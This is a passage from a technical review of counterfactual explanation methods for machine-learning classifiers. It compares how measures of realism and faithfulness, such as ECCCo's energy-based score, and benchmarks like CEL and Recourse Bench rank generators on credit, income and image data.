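In one simulation, the data formed three clusters, and the classifier's output depended only on whether the second of two features exceeded 6. Growing Spheres and Ustun and colleagues' solver changed only that feature, which moved some points into a corner where the simulation never produces data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals fell inside the clusters.

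The researchers then compared the generators on two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, and HELOC records whether American homeowners repaid a credit line. They measured cost as the percentile shift, either summed over the features or taken from the feature that shifted most.

| | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier test | C-CHVAE best, by up to 20 percentage points | C-CHVAE best at every setting |
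| Connectedness | C-CHVAE best, with larger gaps at high step limits | C-CHVAE best at every setting |
| Cost | C-CHVAE has higher total and maximum shifts | C-CHVAE tends to have higher maximum shifts |

As expected, a generator designed to stay near real data does well on tests of nearness to real data. A more informative result is that, on real data, the more typical counterfactuals were usually harder to achieve. The researchers had hoped for the opposite. Their paper opens with an imaginary 22-year-old whom a lender has refused. One suggestion is to pay off some credit card debt and save 400 more, and the alternative includes quadrupling a monthly income of 2,500. The first suggestion is both more typical of real borrowers and easier to achieve.

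HCLS came last on faithfulness, but it explained a support vector machine while the other generators explained a logistic regression, so its low scores may be partly due to the model. Logistic regression is linear, so every valid counterfactual for it is connected under the original definition. The researchers still found differences in connectedness, so their chains presumably consisted of real cases.

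Later generators build the tests into the search. *CARE* (2021) maximises both an outlier score and connectedness, using a clustering algorithm to find the connected groups.

### Adversarial changes as a test of the measures

An adversarial change is a tiny alteration that flips a model's decision without changing the true class, such as changing a few pixels so that a classifier labels a clear 9 as a 7. A measure meant to favor realistic explanations should reject such changes.

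Generators can easily produce such changes. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changes mean to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and prove limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

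Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested whether measures of realism can tell the difference in images. One of their generators follows Wachter and colleagues and makes tiny changes that are hard to see. Another uses a generative network, which has learned to produce images, and makes larger changes that look much more like the target class. The main measures were:

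- IM1 uses autoencoders trained on single classes. It divides the error in reconstructing the counterfactual with the target class's autoencoder by the error with the original class's autoencoder.
- IM2 compares the reconstruction from the target class's autoencoder with that from an autoencoder trained on all classes.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of counterfactuals with real images, using the averages and spread of a neural network's internal values.
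- The oracle score, which the researchers propose themselves, is the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier puts in the same class as the first.

Lower is better for all of these except the oracle score. The digits are from MNIST and the faces from CelebA-HQ, where the task was to add or remove make-up.

| Measure | Digits: tiny changes | Digits: generative | Faces: tiny changes | Faces: generative |
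|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| IM2 (× 100) | 2.46 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| FID | 24.9 | 37.9 | 205.6 | 98.4 |
| Oracle score | 48.3% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 89.9% |

On digits, FID favours the tiny changes, although the second classifier accepts fewer than half of them. On faces, FID ranks the generators correctly, but IM1 and IM2 slightly favour the tiny changes. A measure that works on one dataset can fail on another. Some individual scores were also odd. For example, IM2 rated an almost completely black image as better than a readable 8, probably because an image with little in it is easy to reconstruct.

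The oracle score did better, but it has weaknesses too. It assumes that an adversarial change that fools one classifier won't fool another, which isn't always true. It also varies with the second classifier. When the researchers rescaled the pixel values and retrained their networks, the score for the same tiny changes to digits went from 48 to 73 per cent. The generative method and the other method also explained different classifiers, which may account for some of the gap between the methods.

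The study didn't include the neighbour ratio, which adversarial examples should find harder to pass. A 9 with a few altered pixels is still very close to real 9s, so it will score as realistic on a measure that compares it with all real images. The neighbour ratio compares it only with correctly classified 7s, most of which are far away. The ratio offers less protection when the classes overlap, as they often do in credit data. Connectedness seems to offer less protection than the ratio, since Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples passed. This can happen if a thin strip of wrongly classified inputs joins the main region of the class.

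### Recourse that does not change the true label

Recourse advice can waste a person's effort if following it changes the model's prediction but not the true label. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a bank where human experts can overrule the model. An applicant who follows the advice may get a favourable prediction and still be turned down by the experts. They call recourse non-adversarial if it changes both the model's prediction and the true label, which here means the experts' decision.

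Nobody knows the true label of an invented applicant, so the researchers simulated the experts. They set aside part of the data and labelled each case by a vote among the five most similar cases in that part, using only some of the features. They then trained the model on other cases labelled this way. If the experts rejected a recourse, the simulated person extended the whole change by 10 per cent and tried again, up to five times. Suppose the experts in the loan example required a score of 230,000. B's extra 5,000 in savings would fail, as would 5,500 on the first retry, but 6,050 on the second would succeed.

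The study tested three recourse generators and three methods designed to attack models, using data on law school admissions, credit (two datasets) and reoffending. The attacks did surprisingly well. DiCE and an attack called PGD usually had the largest share of recourse that also changed the true label, and the other two attacks often beat the method of Wachter and colleagues. The attacks also made larger changes, which probably explains much of their success. If a generator stops as soon as it crosses the model's boundary, and the experts' boundary is slightly further away, the true label doesn't change.

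The quality of the model often mattered more than the choice of generator or cost function. Training some models on data with a quarter of the labels flipped lowered their accuracy by only 1.5 to 5 per cent, but people generally needed more retries to get a recourse that worked. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes, helped substantially on the admissions data and less elsewhere. Reweighting the features in the cost function had a small effect.

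These results depend on the simple model that simulated the experts. The study also did not settle whether keeping recourse near real data would make it less adversarial. Leemann and colleagues expect that it would, because a reasonably accurate model should be right more often than chance on inputs that resemble real ones.

More recent work tries to prevent adversarial counterfactuals by constraining the generator or changing the model. *CounterFlow* (2026) takes the first approach, sampling counterfactuals from a generative model of the target class. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model by reusing counterfactuals as adversarial examples during training, and reports that this makes models more robust and their counterfactuals more plausible. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lists both approaches among existing remedies.

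### Faithful to the data or to the model

Robust training may remove a flaw in the model, but a constrained generator leaves the flaw in place and keeps the explanation from showing it to someone who wants to understand the model.

Suppose that, by an accident of training, the lender's model approves anyone with a salary between 70,000 and 80,000 and savings between 25,400 and 25,600, although no past applicant fell in that range. The applicant, who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 saved, could get the loan by saving 400 more. This counterfactual fails both tests. Its nearest approved applicant is still the one with savings of 31,200, so its neighbour ratio is about 19, and refusals surround the pocket. But it describes the model correctly, and an auditor would want to see it. A generator that stays near real approved applicants would return something closer to B, and the auditor would not learn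 about the pocket.

The neighbour ratio also depends very little on the model. It uses the model's decisions only to check that x' is valid and to select the real cases for comparison. Two models that agree on those inputs give the same ratio, no matter how much they differ on other inputs.

Laugel and colleagues would reply that an explanation based on an accident is useless to its recipient, and could be dangerous if the recipient is a doctor relying on a diagnosis. That is a good reason to keep such a counterfactual from a patient or applicant, but not from the engineer responsible for the model. They distinguish faithfulness to the classifier from faithfulness to the data, and conclude that no existing method satisfactorily provides both without access to the training data. The "counterfactual faithfulness" described by Pawelczyk and colleagues is mostly faithfulness to the data.

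### Whether counterfactuals survive a change of model

The best argument for staying near real data is the practical one that a person's recourse should not depend on the quirks of one model when several may fit the same data almost equally well. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper on competing models, which is explicitly about recommendations rather than explaining a decision boundary.

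They first compare costs in theory. The nearest counterfactual with data support (one that could occur in the real population) can't be closer than the nearest counterfactual overall, so requiring data support never lowers the cost. They also state that, with a perfect generative model, this requirement at most doubles it. This bound can't hold for every classifier. If the only approved inputs that occur in the population are far from the applicant, the nearest supported counterfactual could be ten times as far away as the nearest one overall.

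They generated counterfactuals for one model and measured how many were still valid for other models with similar accuracy. Some of these were of the same type with different parameters, and others were of a different type, such as a random forest in place of a linear model. They used C-CHVAE as the method that seeks data support, and Growing Spheres and the solver of Ustun and colleagues as the methods that search for the nearest or lowest-cost counterfactual.

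C-CHVAE's counterfactuals survived more often for almost every pair of models on both Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. The exception was the move from a random forest to linear models on HELOC, where Growing Spheres did slightly better. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also had higher costs, as in the earlier experiments.

Counterfactuals that survive a change of model more often than others can still survive rarely. When the researchers replaced a linear model with random forests on HELOC, only about 4 to 14 per cent of counterfactuals remained valid, regardless of the generator. The new model would probably have refused a borrower who had followed any of this advice.

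Results on the Give Me Some Credit data suggest why data support helps. Most borrowers whom the model correctly approves pay on time, and C-CHVAE's counterfactuals usually include a clean payment record too. The solver of Ustun and colleagues keeps changes small, so it often leaves late payments as they are and changes other features to compensate. Another model may not approve the applicant on that basis. Repairing a payment record is a larger change, but it is likely to improve the applicant's score under different models.

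This is a reason to use data support as a standard for recourse, but it weakens the case for calling data support faithfulness to a model. A counterfactual that works for many models reflects what those models have in common. The accidental pocket in the lender's model would probably disappear with retraining, so the counterfactual that reveals it would score badly on both survival and the oracle score.

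## Closeness to what the model has learned as faithfulness

The neighbour ratio depends little on the model, so a test of faithfulness to one particular model has to compare the counterfactual with something other than real data. Altmeyer and colleagues propose using inputs generated from the model itself.

The motivating example is a handwritten 9 for which the distance-only generator of Wachter and colleagues, a confidence-based generator and REVISE found valid but entirely different counterfactuals. The confidence-based generator repeatedly alters the pixels that most raise the model's confidence, which gives realistic images only if that confidence is well calibrated.

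Altmeyer and colleagues give two parallel definitions. If t is the desired class and θ stands for the model's parameters, then

plausible counterfactual: x' ~ p(x | t)

faithful counterfactual: x' ~ p_θ(x | t)

where ~ means "is a draw from". The first distribution is the true one for the desired class, such as real 7s. The second is the distribution of inputs that the model has learned to associate with the class. If the model has learned the class well, the two are similar, and a faithful counterfactual will usually be plausible too. If it has learned the class badly, a faithful counterfactual should look odd.

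### Generating typical inputs from a classifier

A classifier estimates the probability of a class given an input, but the definition of faithfulness needs the probability of an input given a class. Altmeyer and colleagues get this from the logit, the raw score that a network computes for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. They define the energy of an input as the logit of the desired class with its sign reversed:

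E_θ(x | t) = −logitₜ(x)

This idea comes from energy-based modelling, where an input with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E). Inputs with a high logit for "7" therefore count as typical 7s for that model.

To draw samples from this distribution, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy steps down the energy gradient:

1. Start from a random input.
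2. Move it a little in the direction that lowers the energy most quickly, and add some random noise.
3. Repeat this 500 times and keep the final input as one sample.

Each step has the form

x ← x − (φ/2) · ∇E_θ(x | t) + σ · r

where r is random noise, φ sets the size of the gradient step and σ the size of the noise. (The paper's formula leaves out the gradient symbol ∇, and its appendix drops the minus sign from the energy. Anyone implementing the measure needs both.)

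The unfaithfulness score is the average distance from the counterfactual to n such samples, x̂₁ to x̂ₙ. The implausibility score is the same average for m real cases in the desired class:

unfaithfulness(x') = (1/n) · Σᵢ d(x', x̂ᵢ)

implausibility(x') = (1/m) · Σᵢ d(x', xᵢ)

Lower scores are better on both measures. An earlier implausibility score used only the nearest real case. Altmeyer and colleagues average over many cases because the nearest one might be an outlier. The neighbour ratio has the same risk.

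### How ECCCo searches

Their generator, ECCCo (short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), adds two penalties to the usual search:

minimise over x':  ℓ(M(x'), t) + λ₁ · d(x, x') + λ₂ · E_θ(x' | t) + λ₃ · Ω(x')

The first two terms are the usual prediction loss and distance penalty. With only these two, ECCCo would be the distance-only generator.

The third term lowers the energy of the counterfactual, which moves it towards inputs the model treats as typical of the class. The term comes from a training method that compares the energy of real inputs with that of generated samples. During a counterfactual search, the model's parameters and the samples stay fixed, so the samples' energy is constant and does not affect the gradient. ECCCo can therefore leave out the samples' energy and needs no sampling during the search.

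The fourth term, Ω, penalises uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses cases held back from training to decide which labels are reasonable for a new input. Suppose the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.3 in 90 per cent of the held-back cases. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the reasonable labels for a new applicant are those with a probability of at least 0.3. An applicant with a 0.6 probability of approval gets both "approve" and "refuse", and one with a 0.8 probability gets only "approve". Ω is a smoothed count of these labels, minus an allowance of 0 or 1, so it steers the search away from inputs that could reasonably have several labels.

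A variant, ECCCo+, searches in a version of the data compressed by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

### Results on eight datasets

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ECCCo and ECCCo+ with the three generators from the digit example on three simulated datasets, three tabular datasets about credit and housing, and two image datasets. The models included ordinary neural networks, a convolutional network for images, and joint energy models, which are trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. For some tests they combined five networks into an ensemble. They ran every search until the gradient was close to zero, because stopping as soon as the decision flips would leave most counterfactuals near the decision boundary.

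On the California Housing data, the published results for ensembles were:

| Generator | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Confidence-based | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
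| Distance-only | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo lowers unfaithfulness by 9 per cent compared with the distance-only generator but raises implausibility by 72 per cent. For the joint energy models, it lowers both. REVISE has the lowest implausibility for both kinds of model, and for the joint energy models it is as faithful as ECCCo even though it doesn't use the energy.

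These averages include only valid counterfactuals. ECCCo almost always found one for these two ensembles, but REVISE did so in only 74 per cent of cases for the ordinary networks and 62 per cent for the joint energy models, so its scores may come from easier cases.

Altmeyer and colleagues interpret the implausible counterfactuals for the ordinary networks as an accurate picture of what those networks have learned. The table allows a rough check. REVISE's counterfactuals for the ordinary networks are on average 0.58 from real cases and 3.96 from the model's samples, so the samples must be at least 3.4 from the real cases on average. For the joint energy models, the same reasoning puts the samples at most 2.0 from the real cases. The joint energy models therefore do generate inputs closer to real ones, although their test accuracy is similar (86 per cent, against 88 per cent for the ordinary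 networks). An engineer choosing between the two could learn about this difference from ECCCo's counterfactuals but not from the accuracy figures, though comparing the samples with real data directly would show much the same thing.

The energy penalty accounts for nearly all of ECCCo's gain in faithfulness. For the ordinary networks, the full method has an unfaithfulness of 3.69. Removing the energy penalty raises this to 4.03, almost the same as for the distance-only generator, while removing the uncertainty penalty raises it only to 3.70. These figures do not support the paper's claim that the uncertainty penalty plays an important role.

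Faithful counterfactuals are also further from the original input. For the ordinary networks, the average L1 distance was 1.05 for the distance-only generator, 4.77 for ECCCo and 5.42 for REVISE. For the joint energy models, ECCCo's average was 2.28.

The paper concludes that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned realistic explanations for the data. The housing results fit this conclusion, but some results on simulated data do not. On a dataset of concentric circles, a joint energy model classified practically every test case correctly, yet ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.69, about the same as the distance-only generator's 0.70 and more than twice REVISE's 0.32. This comparison is rough because the averages include invalid counterfactuals, which made up around half of those from each generator.

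### Almost no difference on handwritten digits

The measure does little to resolve the example that motivated it. For images, Altmeyer and colleagues replace Euclidean distance with structural dissimilarity, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast. On the MNIST digits, their results for single networks were:

| Generator | Simple network: unfaithfulness | Simple network: implausibility | Convolutional network: unfaithfulness | Convolutional network: implausibility |
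|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Confidence-based | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Distance-only | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

For the simple network, the three generators that produced the different 7s score 0.247, 0.247 and 0.248. ECCCo beats them by about 2 per cent, and for the convolutional network ECCCo ties with REVISE to three decimal places. The paper marks ECCCo's scores as more than two standard deviations better than the distance-only generator's. But these standard deviations are calculated from the averages of whole runs, which barely vary, so even a tiny gap can exceed two standard deviations.

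One possible reason is that samples from an ordinary digit classifier look like noise, and readable digits are all about equally far from noise. In that case, structural dissimilarity could not tell the generators apart, however faithful their images were.

### Problems with the average distance

Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on a distance chosen for each type of data, and call for more universal measures. The unfaithfulness score also can't be used for decision trees or random forests, because sampling requires gradients. They add that energy-based methods are sensitive to scale and settings, and that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when it lowers the energy.

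ECCCo also has a built-in advantage, because it lowers the same energy as the sampler. Its low unfaithfulness shows that the search works as intended, but is weak evidence that its counterfactuals explain the model better. REVISE's result for the joint energy models is more informative, because REVISE lacks this advantage.

Averaging the distances to the model's samples can also give a better score to a counterfactual where there are no samples than to one that coincides with a sample. Suppose three samples are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The centre is 0.58 from every corner, so its unfaithfulness is 0.58. A counterfactual at one of the corners is at distance 0 from one sample and 1 from the other two, so its unfaithfulness is 0.67. The gap can grow with more samples. If ten samples are all at distance 1 from one another (which requires at least nine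 features), the centre scores 0.67 and each sample scores 0.90. The researchers used ten samples for each counterfactual on real data.

The corner example also shows that a perfectly faithful counterfactual doesn't score zero. Its expected score is the average distance between two random samples from the model, which is larger when the samples vary more. The fall from about 4 for the ordinary networks to about 1.4 for the joint energy models therefore doesn't show that the explanations became almost three times as faithful. An evaluator could make the scores easier to interpret by also reporting the average distance between each model's samples.

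The paper's appendix gives another reason for caution when comparing scores. It reports an early version of ECCCo that penalises the distance to the samples directly instead of the energy. With that penalty switched off, the early version should be identical to ECCCo without its energy penalty. On the housing data with the ordinary ensemble, the two match in implausibility, uncertainty, distance, sparsity and validity, but the early version has an unfaithfulness score of 1.24 and ECCCo has 4.05. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, though the researchers may have scored the two against different samples. Switching the penalty on only lowers the early version's score from 1.24 to 1.23, so its low scores are no evidence that the penalty works.

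### What the samples represent

The unfaithfulness score is reliable only if the samples represent what the model has learned, and several features of the method make this doubtful for an ordinary classifier.

The sampler adds very little noise. With the default settings (φ = 2 and σ = 0.01), each step moves the input by the full gradient and adds noise of size 0.01, while the textbook version of the method would add noise of size √2 (about 1.4). The sampler therefore mostly raises the logit as far as it can, so the samples are closer to extreme members of the class than to typical ones. Altmeyer and colleagues describe their sampler as biased and follow common practice in using it.

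For some models, there is no highest logit. Suppose the lender's model gives approval a logit of (score − 225,000) / 10,000 and refusal a logit of 0. With features measured in MADs, every step raises salary by 2 and savings by 1.5. After 500 steps from the applicant's position, ignoring the noise, the "typical" approved applicant earns about 20 million and has about 2.3 million in savings. Compared with that sample, the counterfactuals from the loan example score as follows:

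| Counterfactual | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|
| A (salary of 100,000) | 1,249 |
| B (savings of 30,000) | 1,249 |
| Salary of 300,000 | 1,241 |

A and B tie because both lie on the decision boundary, and the excessive salary is the most "faithful" of the three. An engineer could prevent this by limiting the inputs to a sensible range, but then the samples would collect at the limits. Networks with ReLU units, which the researchers used for the housing data, can behave the same way because they are linear far from the training data.

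The energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on the network's decisions. Adding the same amount to every logit lowers the energy by that amount but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 for approval and 2 for refusal give a 95 per cent probability of approval, and so do logits of 15 and 12, but the energy falls from about −5 to about −15. The added amount can vary from one input to another, so two models could agree on every decision, with the same confidence, and still have very different learned distributions.

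The loss in standard classifier training depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it does not fit the overall level of the logits to the data. Joint energy training does, because it lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of generated ones. The unfaithfulness score is therefore easier to justify for joint energy models. For ordinary networks, part of the score may reflect the random initialization.

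Even with perfect samples, the definition excludes some counterfactuals that describe the model correctly. For example, if approval scores only slightly higher than refusal in the lender's accidental pocket, the pocket has a low logit and few samples will land in it. The advice to save 400 more would then count as unfaithful, although it is true. The barely altered 9 also counts as unfaithful, although it correctly shows that tiny changes can fool the digit classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues' measure suits someone who wants to know which inputs are typical of a class according to the model. A search near the original input is better for finding isolated errors.

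### Changes in 2026

In *Counterfactual Training*, three of the same researchers dropped ECCCo's uncertainty penalty, reasoning that faithfulness depends mainly on the energy penalty. The housing results agree with this. They also restated the definition so that a faithful counterfactual must belong to the model's learned distribution with a probability close to 1.

Their new implausibility score, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, deals with the empty-centre problem. It compares a whole set of counterfactuals with a whole set of real cases, using a similarity k that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance:

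score = (average k between counterfactuals) + (average k between real cases) − 2 · (average k between a counterfactual and a real case)

In theory, the score is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the real cases are spread equally over the three corners of the triangle, and k = exp(−2 · distance²). Counterfactuals spread over the corners in the same way score 0, while counterfactuals all at the centre score 0.40. The centre would have scored better on average distance. The researchers introduced the new score to measure implausibility, but replacing the real cases with samples from the model would make it measure unfaithfulness.

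The two scores can disagree. The paper tests a training method that aims to make a model's counterfactuals more plausible. On the Adult census data, the method reduced implausibility by 34 per cent as measured by the new score, but by only 0.2 per cent as measured by average distance, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On the simulated half-moons data, the improvement was a clear 20 per cent by average distance and an uncertain 8 per cent by the new score.

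The training method also puts faithful counterfactuals to practical use. During training, it generates counterfactuals for the current model, raises their energy, and lowers the energy of real cases in the desired class. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects balance out. Counterfactuals from ECCCo generally worked better than those from REVISE or the distance-only generator. The researchers expected this, because counterfactuals that depend largely on a separate model contain little information about the faults of the model being trained.

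This supports the claim that ECCCo's counterfactuals carry information about the model, without relying on the unfaithfulness score. The evidence is weaker because the main results also use ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals, and a model trained on one generator's output may do especially well with that generator.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) defines a faithful counterfactual differently, using three conditions: the counterfactual is a realistic image, realistic images very close to it also receive the desired class, and the change from x to x' is perpendicular to the decision boundary. The last condition requires the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular to be close to 1 or −1. In the loan example, measured in MADs, the cosine is 1.0 for the L2 minimum, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so a counterfactual scores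 lower for changing only one feature.

Nobody can check these conditions directly for images, so the paper uses substitutes. One is the share of counterfactuals that also change a retrained model's decision, a measure similar to the survival test Pawelczyk and colleagues ran on credit data.

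## Credit and income models: how the measures rank the same methods

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own generator or measure. Two benchmarks from 2026, *CEL* and *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues), instead run many generators on the same models and score them all with the same formulas.

### How the two benchmarks measure

| | *CEL* | Ahmed and colleagues |
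|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 18 (13 for classification, 5 for regression) | 4 (Adult, COMPAS, Boston house prices, credit) |
| Generators | 14 | 27 |
| Classifiers | Logistic regression, neural network | Linear model, neural network, random forest, Bayesian neural network |
| Cases explained | Test cases outside the target class, in five-fold cross-validation | Up to 50 test cases with an unfavourable prediction |
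| Fixed features | Set separately for each dataset | Sex and age on Adult, sex and age group on credit |
| Validity | Share that reach the target class | Share that reach the target class |
| Proximity | Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed categories for mixed data | Euclidean distance |
| Sparsity | Share of features changed | Number of columns changed |
| Plausibility | Log-likelihood under a density model | Average distance to the five nearest training cases |

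Both benchmarks scale numerical features from 0 to 1, but their scores still aren't comparable. Recourse Bench gives each category its own column, so a change from "married" to "divorced" turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. This counts as two changes and a distance of √2 = 1.41, while a numerical feature that moves across its whole range adds only 1. *CEL* counts the switch from "married" to "divorced" as one change. The rankings can be compared across the two benchmarks, but only with care.

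*CEL* and Recourse Bench also measure plausibility differently. *CEL* trains its density model on cases labelled with the classifier's own predictions, so the score shows how typical the counterfactual is of the desired class. In Recourse Bench, the five neighbours can come from either class, so a generator that barely changes a refused applicant's features can score well because the applicant already resembled other refused applicants.

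### Rankings on credit and income data

Ahmed and colleagues ran 22 of their generators on the credit data with the linear model. The table shows ten of them, with their rank among the 22 in brackets. (The paper cites Give Me Some Credit as the source, but that dataset has no field for sex, so the data probably come from elsewhere.)

| Generator | Validity | Columns changed | Distance from original | Distance to training cases |
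|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-only (Wachter and colleagues) | 100% | 7.72 (10) | 0.128 (1) | 0.170 (5) |
| PROBE | 100% | 20.00 (19) | 0.199 (2) | 0.235 (7) |
| EMC-COLS | 100% | 1.62 (4) | 0.254 (3) | 0.243 (9) |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.00 (1) | 0.331 (4) | 0.335 (15) |
| FACE | 86% | 5.93 (7) | 0.387 (10) | 0.112 (2) |
| Proplace | 100% | 6.02 (8) | 0.444 (11) | 0.151 (4) |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.18 (9) | 0.712 (14) | 0.578 (19) |
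| Growing Spheres | 100% | 2.52 (5) | 1.496 (18) | 1.063 (21) |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 12.18 (16) | 2.118 (21) | 1.037 (20) |
| CFVAE | 100% | 12.82 (17) | 2.137 (22) | 0.026 (1) |

EMC-COLS is the expected-cost method of Yadav and colleagues. FACE searches for paths through real cases, and CFVAE trains an autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly. PROBE and Proplace are both meant to produce recourse that stays valid if conditions change slightly.

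The measures conflict most clearly in the last row, where CFVAE's counterfactuals are the closest to real cases but the furthest from the original input. A distance of 2.137 is equivalent to changing two categories and moving a numerical feature across three quarters of its range. CoGS has the sparsest counterfactuals but ranks 15th for plausibility.

PROBE ranks second for proximity even though it changes all 20 columns. Its average distance is 0.199, whereas changing sex from 0 to 1 would put a counterfactual at a distance of at least 1. If the columns include sex, as the description of the data implies, PROBE usually changes it by a fraction, so the counterfactual is very near but doesn't describe a possible person. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with race in the law school data.

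Rankings also change with the data. On Adult, again with the linear model, CFVAE falls from first to 19th of 21 for plausibility. CFRL, a generator trained by reinforcement learning, ranks first for plausibility but 18th for proximity.

*CEL* found similar conflicts across seven classification datasets, including Adult and three about credit. CADEX, which builds counterfactuals in the same way as adversarial examples, had the best proximity but only moderate plausibility (fit to the data) and only moderate validity on data that mix numbers and categories. DiCE changed the fewest features but also had only moderate plausibility. PPCEF, which uses a density model in its search, did well on validity and plausibility and came second for proximity.

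### The same generator in different benchmarks

C-CHVAE, the autoencoder method that Pawelczyk and colleagues built to keep counterfactuals near real data, ranks third for proximity among the seven local methods compared in *CEL* and has high plausibility. On the credit data in Recourse Bench, it ranks near the bottom on both measures. The datasets, settings and formulas differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how good C-CHVAE is.

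One possible cause is the software. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues warn that benchmarks often use different implementations of the same algorithms and measures, which makes reliable comparison impossible. They met this problem when testing five generators on image classifiers. Some generators required PyTorch networks and others Keras, so the researchers trained most of the networks twice. The two versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. For one network they instead converted the weights between the two systems, and a generator that worked elsewhere then failed on almost every image.

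Ahmed and colleagues checked some of their implementations by repeating experiments from the original papers. They counted a score as reproduced if it was within 15 per cent of the published one. They reproduced all 32 scores for CFVAE, 36 of 72 for ROAR, the robust method of Upadhyay and colleagues, and one of four for Growing Spheres, with large differences in sparsity. They made no such comparison for C-CHVAE or the distance-only generator.

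Growing Spheres is supposed to find the nearest counterfactual, yet it ranks 18th for proximity on the credit data and last on Adult. An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022), found almost the opposite. Of the four generators it compared on diabetes and breast cancer data, Growing Spheres had the best proximity on both and the generator of Wachter and colleagues had the worst.

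Scores can change within one benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their COMPAS experiment with four random samples of people and described the variation as minor. But DiCE's average distance for the linear model was 0.348 in the main results and 1.245 in the repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.079 in the latter. Different samples are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so some other setting probably changed.

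### Averages over successful cases

As in the study of uncertain causal graphs, leaving failures out of an average can flatter a generator that fails on difficult cases.

Recourse Bench appears to average only over the people for whom a method succeeded. On Adult with the neural network, the distance-only generator succeeded for 22 of 50 people (44 per cent) and changed 3.773 columns on average. That average matches 83 changes divided by 22 people, and no whole number of changes divided by 50 gives 3.773.

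On the same data with the linear model, this generator has the best average distance, 0.084, but it found valid counterfactuals for only 34 people. The next best, ClaPROAR, has an average of 0.164 over all 50. The ranking would reverse if the 16 missing counterfactuals had an average distance above

(50 × 0.164 − 34 × 0.084) / 16 = 0.33

This is plausible if the search failed on people far from the decision boundary, but the published averages can't show whether it did.

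Stępka and colleagues avoid part of the problem by printing coverage, the share of people for whom a generator finds a counterfactual, next to the other scores. Their results on German credit data show how much it matters:

| Generator | Average distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.62 | 13% |
| Actionable Recourse | 1.01 | 23% |
| Cadex | 1.38 | 97% |
| DiCE | 1.69 | 100% |

A lender choosing by proximity alone would pick CEM, which finds no counterfactual for 87 per cent of refused applicants. On COMPAS, Actionable Recourse has an average distance of only 0.07, but its coverage rounds to zero.

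Measures of realism can also favour methods that often fail. In the image experiments of Kareem and colleagues, a generator called PIECE reached the intended class in only 27 per cent of attempts on handwritten digits, but it had some of the best plausibility scores because the researchers calculated them over successful counterfactuals only. In *CEL*, a method called AReS, which looks for a single change that works for a whole population, produced closer counterfactuals than its rivals when it succeeded, but its validity on Adult was 17 per cent.

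Researchers can compare two generators fairly on the people for whom both succeeded, although this leaves out the hardest cases. They could also assign a large distance to every failure, but the ranking might then depend on the distance they choose. Reporting coverage next to each average avoids this choice.

### Averages that hide differences between people

Even with full coverage, the average distance can differ from every applicant's actual distance. If one generator gives every applicant a counterfactual at a distance of 0.35, and another gives half of them one at 0.10 and the other half one at 0.60, both average 0.35, but the second is much worse for the applicants at 0.60.

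On Adult with the neural network, PROBE succeeded for 13 people and changed an average of 29.8 of the 51 columns. That average could come from changing about 30 columns for everyone, or from changing all 51 for some people and only a few for others.

Kareem and colleagues broke down PIECE's average success rate by original and target digit. It succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9, but only 9 per cent of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6. For 79 per cent of images, it could reach at least one other digit. An evaluator who tested only one easy target for each image would therefore get a very different result from the overall 27 per cent. Kareem and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that averages can unfairly favour a method when its performance differs between subgroups. For a lender, these subgroups might be men and women, or applicants with short and long credit histories.

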